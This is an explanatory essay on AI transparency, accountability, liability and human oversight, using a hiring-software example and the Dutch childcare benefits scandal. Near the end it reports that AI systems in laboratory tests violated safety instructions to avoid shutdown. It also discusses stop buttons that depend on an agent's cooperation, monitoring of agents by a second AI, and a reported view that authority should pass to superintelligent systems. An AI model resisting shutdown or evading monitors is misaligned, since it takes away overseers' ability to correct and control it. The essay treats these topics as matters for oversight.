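An employer who buys hiring software built on one of these models would struggle to judge the model from what its developer publishes. Twelve of the 13 companies disclosed tests of their model's capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat them. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so good results may partly reflect training on the same questions. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic information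 about the model, such as its size and architecture. Wan and colleagues observe that many of these companies publish a model card or technical report that omits the essentials.

It is also not enough for a company to publish its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all did so and still scored in the bottom half. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, so fuller disclosure is possible.

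The 2025 edition of the index still appeared to be the latest in early December 2026, although a journal published Wan and colleagues' paper in 2026. A narrower review, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), examined how 13 organisations document their models' effects after release and found uneven progress. The review covered more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

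### From disclosure to control

Calls for transparency often rest on the argument that if an organisation releases information, people will understand it and use it to bring the system under control. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the assumption that being able to see a system means being able to know how it works and govern it. They ask whether anyone can ever open a "black box", and whether opening it would be enough.

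The index suggests that voluntary disclosure is fragile. The researchers received reports from 14 of the 19 companies they contacted in 2024, but from only 7 of 23 in 2025. One company declined because it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said that its team was too busy. Companies that do disclose can also choose what to show. Only 4 of the 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results at launch, far fewer than published capability tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because capability results help to sell a product, while risk results could increase a company's legal liability. A legal duty to disclose can take away some of a company's choice about what to show.

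People may also not read or understand what a company releases. Smith and Luka, whose work Google funded, report a survey of 400 end users, developers and policymakers, in which only 32% of the end users had ever opened a model card. End users wanted sources, privacy information and signs of how confident the system was, while developers and policymakers cared more about training data and independent audits. Model cards may still work well for the people who build and buy systems, but publishing one is not enough to inform the applicant.

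Experts too can struggle to understand a system if they receive only part of it. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Facebook's News Feed, which selects posts for one person by relating her data to other people's. Someone who obtained the algorithm without the data would learn nothing about why she saw a particular post.

The last step is for someone to act. Jakko Kemper and Daan Kolkman, in *Transparent to whom* (2018), conclude that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. Such an audience needs a reason to look, the skill to find faults, and a way to make the organisation respond. The rejected applicant has a reason to look, but usually lacks the skill and any way to force a response. She cannot switch to another supplier, as a dissatisfied buyer could, because the employer chose the software.

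Disclosure can work even if few people read it, because one journalist, union or lawyer can act for thousands of applicants. It may also change an organisation before anyone outside reads it, since a modeller who has to report error rates for applicants with career gaps must first measure them. The index offers some support for this. In 2024 companies set up internal procedures to prepare their reports, and in 2025 the discussions that followed the first round of scoring raised scores by almost 10 points on average. An informed audience thus obtained more information by asking precise questions. But the researchers could not compel answers, and half of the companies that had submitted reports in 2024 did not do so again. Disclosure to a regulator or court is more likely to lead to control than publication alone, because these bodies can compel answers.

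### Reasons to withhold information

Organisations sometimes have good reasons to withhold information. Publishing a hiring model's training data, for example, would expose the career histories of former applicants. Removing names may not protect them, because an employer, a degree and a few dates can be enough to identify someone. But an applicant can correct her own file without seeing anyone else's, and an auditor can examine the data in a secure setting without taking a copy.

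Another worry is that people will game a system once they know how it works. De Laat shows that whether this does harm depends on what the system measures. If hotel owners learn that guests rate cleanliness, they clean the rooms, and everyone benefits. A predictive model, however, may rely on signs that only correlate with good performance. If applicants learn that a hiring model gives higher scores to CVs containing a certain phrase, they can add it without becoming any better at the job, and the phrase soon stops predicting anything. Applicants also have good reason to question a score that a phrase can raise so much. Gaming is therefore a serious concern for fraud detection, but much less so for a requirement such as a driving licence, which applicants can meet only by getting one.

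Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Yet IBM earned every available point for disclosing the resources behind its model, including its data, computing power and cost, which shows that secrecy on these points is partly a choice. Some developers may not be able to do the same, since IBM sells mainly to other businesses and companies of that kind generally scored higher. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from disclosing their training data.

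Security is a stronger reason for withholding details that would help an attacker, such as exact instructions for bypassing a safety filter, than for withholding a general description of safeguards. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed how they protect their model's weights from theft. Anthropic and Google had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

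A common reply to all these objections is *tiered access*, which gives different people different amounts of information. De Laat concludes that, at least for now, only oversight bodies should have full transparency, and that extending it to the public is normally inadvisable. In the hiring case, a regulator could inspect the model and its training data in confidence, the employer would get the documentation, and the applicant would get her own record and the reasons for her score.

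Under this arrangement the public has to trust the regulator. An agency may be short of staff or too close to the companies it inspects, and outsiders who see none of its work cannot tell. Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead to information being disclosed privately rather than publicly, and argues that this cannot create the trust and accountability that public transparency makes possible. Regulators could partly address this concern by publishing their findings while keeping the underlying data confidential. They could state which system they tested and how, what error rates they found for which groups, and what the company changed afterwards. Researchers and journalists could then judge whether the inspection was thorough, although they would still have to take the regulator's word for the data.

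## What accountability requires

A regulator that can inspect a hiring model has the information it needs to call the company to account. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, also requires the company to be obliged to explain itself to the regulator, answer its questions and face possible consequences.

Each of these conditions excludes something that people often call accountability. A company that publishes a report when it chooses has no duty to do so, and a report addressed to the general public has no particular forum. Consulting applicants before buying the software is participation rather than accountability, which concerns what an actor has already done. Accountability can still shape conduct in advance, since a manager who expects questions next year may act differently now.

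Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences, even if nobody imposes any, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanctions" so that ombudsmen count as forums. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, but they often obtain redress, and others, such as parliament, can apply the pressure.

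A public body usually faces several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of "many eyes". In the hospital case, other epidemiologists would ask whether the institute's method was sound, an audit office whether it spent its money well, a court whether the minister acted lawfully, and parliament whether she took a sensible risk. The minister could satisfy the court and still lose her post if parliament thought the risk unwise.

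### Cause, blame, liability and answers

People use "responsible" for several different relations, and any of them can hold without the others that matter in a given case.

| Relation | Meaning | A case that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Someone's conduct contributed to the outcome | A recruiter's honest ratings from ten years ago end up in the training data and lower an applicant's score |
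| Moral responsibility | Someone deserves blame or praise | An engineer hides a fault in a model, but a colleague happens to fix it before release and nobody finds out |
| Legal liability | The law can make someone pay or punish them | A firm buys the software company after the harm and takes on its debts |
| Answerability | Someone owes another person an explanation | A lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own and owes the parents an account, though they cannot punish him |
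| Accountability | Someone must answer to a forum that can judge and impose consequences | A new minister must defend in parliament what officials did before she arrived |

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* treats answerability as the first step of accountability, followed by questioning and consequences. A company can therefore answer every letter from rejected applicants without being accountable to them. The distinction between blame and accountability matters most for AI, because a well-known argument that nobody is to blame for what a learned system does can be mistaken for an argument that nobody has to answer for it.

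### The responsibility gap

That argument dates from 2004. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary machines. An operating manual tells the user what a machine will do, and so passes control of it from the maker to her. If she burns down her house while using a candle properly, she is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias argues that machines which learn upset this arrangement:

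1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently.
2. The maker of a learning machine cannot foresee or control what it will learn.
3. The operator cannot do so either. No manual can list behaviour that the machine has yet to acquire, and the machine may work too fast, or have too much more information than she does, for her to supervise it.
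4. So neither of them can fairly be responsible for what the machine then does.

Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but it could not have predicted this wait. Mistakes are part of how such a system learns, so the wait does not show that anyone built it badly. Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, and must therefore find a way to deal with the gap in its morals and laws.

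The second premise applies better to the lift than to many hiring models. A provider that stops changing a model after training can test the finished version before selling it. Testing won't reveal which applicant the model will misjudge, and Matthias holds that a statistical success rate does not settle who is responsible for a single error. But a company that knows its model rejects 5 in 100 suitable applicants can foresee that it will wrong some people and decide whether that is acceptable.

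Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without proper warning of their dangers, but he sets this aside as a separate point, whereas many critics consider it the main one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that a military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians. The same goes for a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. Both could foresee the danger, even though they could not foresee the particular death.

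Fault is harder to find when using the system was the sensible choice. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, describe a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign, he defers to it, and the patient dies. His decision helped to cause the death, but Lang and colleagues think he should not bear all the blame. They want clinicians, hospitals and developers to voluntarily share the remaining responsibility, even though strictly speaking they do not deserve blame. If a hospital declined, the family would have nobody to turn to.

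Perhaps society can tolerate some gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a proposal by Simpson and Müller, who point out that people accept that bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone took reasonable care. Simpson and Müller would accept the same of AI if its makers had reduced the risk as far as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are tolerable, but object that this standard encourages engineers to decide how much risk other people should bear. They also warn that if designers and operators can routinely excuse themselves, they have less reason to prevent harm, and victims are less likely to be compensated.

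People can also have duties because of their role. According to Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, a person must answer for harm if she helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against it, whether or not she was at fault. This is why a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own owes the parents more than a remark about bad luck. Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. The owner has fitted fuel-saving tyres with less grip, and the car skids. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, so the engineer and the owner both have to answer for it. Kiener concludes that AI makes many people responsible, and that the difficulty is how to deal with them all.

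Matthias could accept most of this, because Kiener has shifted the focus from blame to answers. But a forum needs answers first. The executive on the 34th floor might find nobody to blame for his wait, but he could still ask why the owner installed a system with no limit on waiting times and whether anyone acted on earlier complaints.

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, have revived the dispute. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to them. It argues that no user, developer or deployer has complete control over what an agent does, and that the law cannot treat the agent as responsible. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a "mirage" and holds designers responsible for how they built the system, deployers for the setting in which they placed it, and operators for checking its output. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues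 that the supposedly new problem reduces to older ones about groups, including the problem of many hands.

### Many hands and the nearest human

Bovens describes what organisations do as the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Committees change their members and officials move on, so an outsider can seldom tell who contributed what. He sets out four ways for a forum to respond to this problem.

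An oversight body can hold a whole organisation to account, so that it doesn't have to work out who did what. It can hold the person at the top to account, as parliaments do with ministers. It can treat every member as answerable for what the organisation does, though Bovens considers this fair only in special cases such as a small cabinet. Or it can judge individuals by what each of them did, which is the fairest approach but needs the most evidence.

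Holding the organisation to account works less well when the people responsible work for different organisations. An employer may buy scoring software from one company, which built it on a second company's language model and trained it on a third's records. If a court calls the employer, the employer will point to the software company, which may point to the model. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) describes other barriers to accountability for computer systems: people excuse faults as inevitable "bugs" or blame the computer itself, and companies own systems without accepting liability for them.

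Sometimes the wrong person gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, as EPIC summarises the idea, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. One case is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off and the pilots had only minutes to work out what was happening. They made serious mistakes, but the design of the automation had helped to put them in that position.

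A recruiter who has two minutes for each file is in a similar position if the software company's contract states that "the customer makes all final decisions". Forecasting staff may be in that position too. Adam, Osmaan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Predicting pandemics, predicting people* that responsibility for public health AI is spread across developers, vendors, epidemiologists and authorities, and can then fall unfairly on the operator. To judge an operator fairly, a forum has to ask what she could see, how long she had, and whether anyone would have backed her if she had overruled the system.

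### What assessments and audits supply

Organisations often respond to demands for accountability with an assessment or an audit. These supply some of Bovens's conditions and omit others.

In an *impact assessment*, an organisation thinks through a system's likely effects while it can still change or abandon the plan. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) collected 181 documents and found 38 that gave practical guidance on assessing AI. The 38 ranged from short blog posts to elaborate manuals and did not fully agree on content or method. Stahl and colleagues conclude that such assessments are best understood as a way to stimulate reflection and discussion. An assessment also leaves a record of what the organisation expected. If an employer wrote that its software might mark down people with career breaks, a court can later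 ask what the employer did about it. But accountability also requires a forum, which means someone outside the organisation must have the right to read the assessment and ask about it.

An *internal audit* adds questioning by staff auditors, who can usually see more than any outsider, including code, emails and complaints. However, *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) explains that a developer that checks itself is the actor giving the account, the forum judging it and the body deciding what to do. US bank regulators tried to reduce this conflict in their guidance on financial models, which called for "effective challenge" by people who are competent, independent of those who built the model, and influential enough to get it changed. That can make an internal audit much better, but the rejected applicant still has no part in it.

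In a *third-party audit*, someone from outside the company judges the system against a standard. The value of the audit depends on what the auditor can access. An auditor of a hiring system who receives only the finished model can test whether it scores groups differently. She needs the logs to learn whether recruiters ever overrule it, and if they never do, she has to talk to them to learn why. A company that limits its auditor to the model can therefore pass an audit that never examines how it hires people.

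An auditor's independence depends largely on who chooses her, who pays her and who decides whether to publish her findings. If the company she audits does all three, she may lose the client by reporting serious faults, and the public may never see her report. A regulator could instead appoint auditors and charge companies for the cost, although regulators also have limited budgets and their own reasons to avoid embarrassment.

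Even an independent auditor with full access can seldom impose consequences. Bovens notes that public audit offices expose waste and mismanagement but usually leave it to parliament to act. An audit of hiring software is likewise only advisory unless someone else acts on it. A regulator might order changes, or large employers might refuse to buy a product that had failed its audit.

Another weakness is that labels and certificates for AI tend to check systems late. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) examined the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which held 938 tools in July 2025. Of these, 24 were labels or certificates, which mostly covered testing and monitoring, and much less often the design of a system or the collection of its data. Papademas and colleagues warn that checking a system only once it exists encourages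 box-ticking, because faults built in at the start may by then be too expensive to fix.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority ruined thousands of families even though auditors, courts, an ombudsman and parliament oversaw it. Between about 2005 and 2019, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or rule-breakers and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, in many cases tens of thousands of euros. Under its "all-or-nothing" reading of the law, a parent who could not prove that she had paid her own small contribution to the childcare costs lost the whole benefit.

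From 2013 a machine-learning model scored applications for the risk of error, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International (2021) reported in *Xenophobic Machines* that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that officials were not told why an application had scored highly. The model was only part of the problem. People had chosen the all-or-nothing reading, and in the best-known group of cases investigators stopped parents' benefits because the parents used a particular childminding agency.

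Officials first failed in their duty to explain. Parents received demands for money without being told what they had done wrong, and when some later obtained their files, officials had blacked out much of the text.

Attempts to question the authority failed both internally and in parliament. In 2017 one of the authority's legal advisers wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Members of parliament who asked about the affair received incomplete answers.

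The courts failed to hold the authority to account. The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, could have overturned the authority's decisions, but it accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. In 2017, the National Ombudsman had already criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, but an ombudsman's recommendations are not binding, and the authority did not pay at the time.

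The consequences came late and were uneven. After a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, the government resigned two months before a scheduled election, and the same prime minister led the next government. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, so one part of the state paid another with public money. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case. Bovens had noted in 2007 that Dutch law did not make central state bodies criminally liable.

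Little of this fits the idea of a responsibility gap. Officials knew about the nationality factor because people had added it, and the authority's own lawyer had warned it about its conduct. But no single forum had the facts, asked the right question and could enforce its answer.

The inquiries led to changes. The state offered each recognised victim at least €30,000, the Council of State abandoned its earlier reading of the law, and a new law allowed officials to take hardship into account. The government opened a public register of algorithms in 2022, and the data protection authority set up a unit in 2023 to coordinate their supervision. The register and the unit mainly make it easier to get information about algorithms and question their use. When the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022, six failed its basic requirements, and in 2024 a second parliamentary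 committee warned that a similar scandal could happen again.

### Who pays

Courts can order compensation, which is what many victims need most. Under ordinary fault rules, a claimant has to prove that someone was careless and that the carelessness caused her loss. A job applicant who cannot see the model or the employer's instructions to its recruiters will struggle to prove either.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had led to the system's output. O'Shaughnessy presents the proposal as an attempt to make liability work even though algorithms are opaque. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect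 of agreement.

A separate EU directive on defective products, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software. Liability under it is *strict*, meaning an injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. The maker can therefore be liable even if it could not have foreseen what a particular machine would learn, although the directive leaves companies some defences. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. A rejected job applicant would generally have to rely on discrimination or data protection law instead.

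Members of the US Congress have proposed going further. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Under such a rule, a developer could be liable if its agent broke into another company's computers, even if the developer never intended it. The rule might not help a job applicant with a low score, because a hiring model that marks down career breaks may be doing what its makers intended.

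Strict liability has limits even where it applies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a rich company can treat compensation as a running cost, and that liability does not cover risky behaviour that happens to cause no provable harm. It also determines who pays without necessarily revealing why the harm happened, which the Dutch parents wanted to know as well.

The man whose hip operation the minister postponed would probably get nothing from a court and would have to turn to parliament instead. If the institute did careful work and the minister stayed within her powers, nobody broke a legal duty to him, even if the wave turned out to be small and he spent months in pain for no benefit.

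## What human oversight requires

Courts and parliaments usually step in after something has gone wrong. An overseer can act earlier, for example by correcting an applicant's score before the rejection goes out. Whether the overseer can do this depends on the job the organisation assigns, and "human in the loop" covers very different jobs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, note that people use it both for someone who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation.

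### Approving and monitoring

Suppose scoring software recommends that an employer reject an applicant. Under one arrangement, nothing happens until a recruiter clicks "reject". Under another, the software sends the rejection after 24 hours unless she stops it. Baum and Laux argue that these arrangements differ in kind, not just in how much authority the machine has, although a well-known scale of automation puts them on neighbouring levels. In the first, there is no decision without the recruiter, so they compare her to a gate and reserve the term "in the loop" for her position. In the second, the software can finish without her, so they compare her to a switch that can redirect the process and call her position "on the loop".

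On one account, human oversight means being on the loop and being prepared and able to intervene, to reduce the risks substantially. A recruiter who clicks "reject" 300 times a day without reading the files is in the loop but oversees nothing. An attentive overseer may let hundreds of outputs pass and still do her job, because she would have stopped a bad one.

An overseer who works with a delay can still step in before an output takes effect. A recruiter might check the week's rejections on Friday, before the software sends them. An overseer can also review past outputs, like the official who compares the hospital forecasts with the number of beds patients filled. His review comes too late for decisions the minister has already made, but it may lead the institute to change its model. People can also set limits in advance and revise them when they see the results. Baum and Laux give the example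 of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. No driver could intervene in time, but someone can adjust how close an obstacle must come before the car brakes.

Often the same person makes the decisions and oversees the system, which creates a conflict. A recruiter who has to fill posts quickly has little reason to look for faults in software that helps her do it. Where an employer cannot afford a separate overseer, Baum and Laux suggest someone independent should at least review the overall pattern of decisions. They also suggest the software could show the recruiter where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

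### Article 22 and Article 14

EU law has separate rules on whether a person takes part in a decision and whether people can oversee a system effectively. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts significant decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". Lawyers widely read this as requiring a person to take part in the decision. On the wording alone, an employer might comply by having a recruiter approve every rejection without thinking. The EU's data protection authorities tried to close that loophole in 2018 guidelines, under which a decision with only token human involvement still counts as solely automated.

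In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice also held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even when a person formally makes the final decision. If a bank relies heavily on the score, having a clerk sign the refusal may not be enough to avoid Article 22.

Article 14 of the AI Act, which applies to hiring systems only from December 2027, requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. According to the European Commission's text, the overseers must be able to:

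- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a "stop" button or something similar.

They need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so providers, and eventually courts, will have to work out what each system requires.

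For remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers can drop this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm in these settings.

Baum and Laux conclude that good oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than the human presence Article 22 seems to require. That is plausible if the aim is to catch errors. But Article 14 would let software reject an applicant without anyone opening her file, as long as overseers could effectively have intervened. Article 22 fits better with the view that applicants deserve a hearing. It also gives applicants a right, whereas Article 14 mainly sets requirements for how providers build their systems.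 An employer may have to comply with both.

### What makes an overseer effective

The AI Act does not define "effective" oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the aim of oversight and argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | How a recruiter could fall short |
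|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The hiring manager ignores her overrides |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | She sees a score of 2 but not the employment record behind it |
| Self-control | She can choose a course of action and carry it out | After four hours of similar files she can no longer concentrate |
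| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | Her bonus depends on filling posts quickly |

Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible. Effective oversight therefore requires a morally responsible person who also has the right intentions. A forum can use these conditions to recognise a moral crumple zone, in which an operator takes the blame for a system she could not control. If the recruiter's overrides never had any effect, she lacked causal power, and a court should question whoever designed her job. Overseers themselves seem to sense when they lack these conditions. In an experiment with a simulated drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash.

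Article 14 covers the conditions unevenly. Overriding and stopping a system correspond to causal power, and understanding the system and its output correspond to knowledge. The law barely addresses intentions, although the threat of penalties may influence them. Sterz and colleagues also note that the list of abilities does not mention the system's input. A recruiter could understand the software and read every score correctly, yet miss that it had recorded the wrong degree for a candidate.

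*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a later framework, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It groups the influences on oversight into technical, human and organisational factors. Technical factors include the model's reliability, the screen design, warnings, and displays of uncertainty. Human factors include the overseer's knowledge, skills and motivation. Organisational factors include time, resources and a clear division of responsibilities.

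Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for signals that something is wrong, which an overseer collects until she has enough evidence to intervene. She can fail because a signal is not available to her, because she overlooks it, or because she misreads it. Each failure needs a different remedy. Training will not help a recruiter notice a missing degree if the software never shows her the record, and showing her more records will not help if she has 15 seconds for each.

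*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops in which four groups of three people with a background in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers. Many checked every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer that the AI tended to misjudge. The workshops were small and recorded what participants experienced, not how many errors they caught. Still, people who find a task pointless are unlikely to keep doing it carefully.

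Accountability can also weaken oversight if overseers must justify disagreeing with a system but not agreeing with it. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who must file a report each time she overrides a system may stop overriding it. An employer could avoid this by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the recruiter agreed with the software. Seeing the software's score first can also anchor a recruiter's judgement and make her notice mainly the evidence that fits the score, so she may do better to form her own view of the file beforehand.

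An overseer's judgment may not stay independent of the AI system for long. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that its way of assessing risk has shaped her own. She may then miss the same patients the system misses. Gaube and colleagues add that people who hand a task to AI get less practice at it and may lose the expertise they need to oversee it.

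A reviewer who checks files one at a time cannot see unfairness that appears only across many applicants. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend at least three layers of oversight: people who check individual outputs, people who study the system's behaviour over time, and people who make sure it complies with laws and contracts. Adding people does not guarantee more oversight, however. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two formally designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the work to the other.

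### When overseers reduce errors

The conditions leave open how much knowledge is "enough". For yes-or-no decisions, simple arithmetic gives a minimum.

Let *e* be the share of outputs that the system gets wrong. Let *c* be the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that she wrongly overrides. In *N* cases, the system makes *e* × *N* errors, of which she removes *e* × *c* × *N*. It gets (1 − *e*) × *N* cases right, of which she spoils (1 − *e*) × *f* × *N*. She reduces the number of errors only if she removes more than she adds:

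*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

As an illustration, suppose software sorts 1,000 applicants into "suitable" and "unsuitable" and is wrong about 10% of them, making 100 errors. An overseer corrects 30 of these errors but also wrongly overrides 5% of the 900 correct results, which adds 45 new errors and raises the total to 115. Her employer may still believe that she reduced errors, because it can point to the 30 applicants whose results she corrected.

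The more accurate the system, the less often an overseer can wrongly override a correct result before she does more harm than good. The table shows this limit for an overseer who corrects 30% of the system's errors.

| System's error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors she corrects | Break-even rate of wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 1.6% |
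| 2% | 20 | 6 | 0.6% |

If the software is wrong 2% of the time, the overseer can wrongly change at most five of the 980 correct results and still leave the employer better off. An overseer who improved the results of last year's software could therefore make this year's worse, even if she is just as good at her job.

Showing the overseer only the cases where the system is most likely to be wrong can improve the balance. Suppose the software, still wrong 10% of the time, flags its 100 least certain results, and 40 of them are errors. The same overseer, who corrects 30% of errors and spoils 5% of right results, now removes 12 errors and adds 3, so the total falls from 100 to 91. Sterz and colleagues describe a related method, in which the system offers a set of possible answers that very probably contains the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it without a person.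 Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. But with such methods nobody checks for errors in results the system rates as more certain, which in the example account for 60 of the 100 errors.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. If correcting an error prevents a harm of size *a*, and overriding a correct result causes a harm of size *b*, she helps only if *e* × *c* × *a* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *b*. In the first example, she removed 30 errors and added 45, so oversight is worthwhile if *a* is more than 1.5 times *b*. That could well be true if she reviews only rejections, because each correction then gives a suitable person a chance of a job, while each wrong override makes the employer spend an hour interviewing someone unsuitable. The applicant and the employer may weigh these harms differently, and the formula does not determine which weighting is right.

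The averages also do not show who benefits. An overseer might reduce errors overall but increase them for older applicants, so an employer would have to measure *c* and *f* separately for different groups. In hiring, measuring them is difficult even for the whole pool, because the employer seldom learns how well a rejected applicant would have done. The employer could mix in some files with known mistakes, such as a wrong degree, to see how many the overseer finds.

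### AI agents

A person can review a hiring score before acting on it, but an AI agent may send emails, change files and place orders for hours, with each step depending on earlier ones. If an agent took 5,000 actions overnight, 5 of them harmful, a person who spent 20 seconds on each action would need almost 28 hours to check them all.

If she reviews 100 actions at random instead, each harmful action has a 2% chance of being in her sample. The chance that all five are missing is about 0.98 to the fifth power, or 90%, so she has only about a 10% chance of seeing any harmful action. To have a 95% chance, she would have to review about 2,250 actions. She also has to recognise the harm, and if she does so only 30% of the time, her chance of catching any in the sample of 100 falls to about 3%.

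Random samples are much better at revealing common faults than rare ones. If 250 of an agent's 5,000 actions were faulty, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one. Organisations can therefore use sampling to estimate how often the agent goes wrong, but not to prevent rare disasters.

An organisation can require a person's approval for selected actions by an AI agent, such as payments, deletions or messages to customers. That person is then in the loop for these actions even if nobody watches the rest. Choosing which actions need approval is difficult. A long list will produce hundreds of requests, which the person may start to approve by habit, while a short list may leave out an action that nobody thought of as dangerous. An agent can also do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent, for example by collecting personal details from several files and combining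 them in a public document.

With logs, people can find out afterwards what an agent did, undo some of it and tighten the limits for its next run, but they cannot recall a sent email. A complete log of 5,000 actions also takes a long time to read, so somebody has to decide which parts matter.

A second AI system could help by reading the whole log and passing suspicious actions to a person. Suppose it flags four of the five harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones. The reviewer then has about 104 actions to check, roughly as many as in the random sample, but four are harmful. That is a large improvement, although 100 of the flags are false alarms and she may get used to dismissing them. She also depends on the second system, as the recruiter depends on the score. If both systems have the same blind spot, for instance because they learned from similar data, the fifth harmful action may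 be one that neither would classify as harmful.

All of these methods work better if the agent follows its instructions. The United Nations panel reports that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will do so, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. To avoid being shut down, AI systems in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions. A "stop" button that works only if the system cooperates gives an overseer little causal power. The AI Act's preamble, as set out in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, addresses this problem by stating that a system should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that it cannot override.

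Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many agents interact, and suggest that such systems may need guardrails before deployment. Baum and Laux likewise expect limits set in advance to remain workable when agents act too fast for people to react. An agent that has no access to a company's bank account cannot empty it, whether or not anyone is watching. But limits make an agent less useful, and a company under pressure to save time may loosen them one by one.

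### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much people should keep deciding for themselves. The news site Axios reported on the dispute on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed people familiar with discussions at Anthropic, who said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people.

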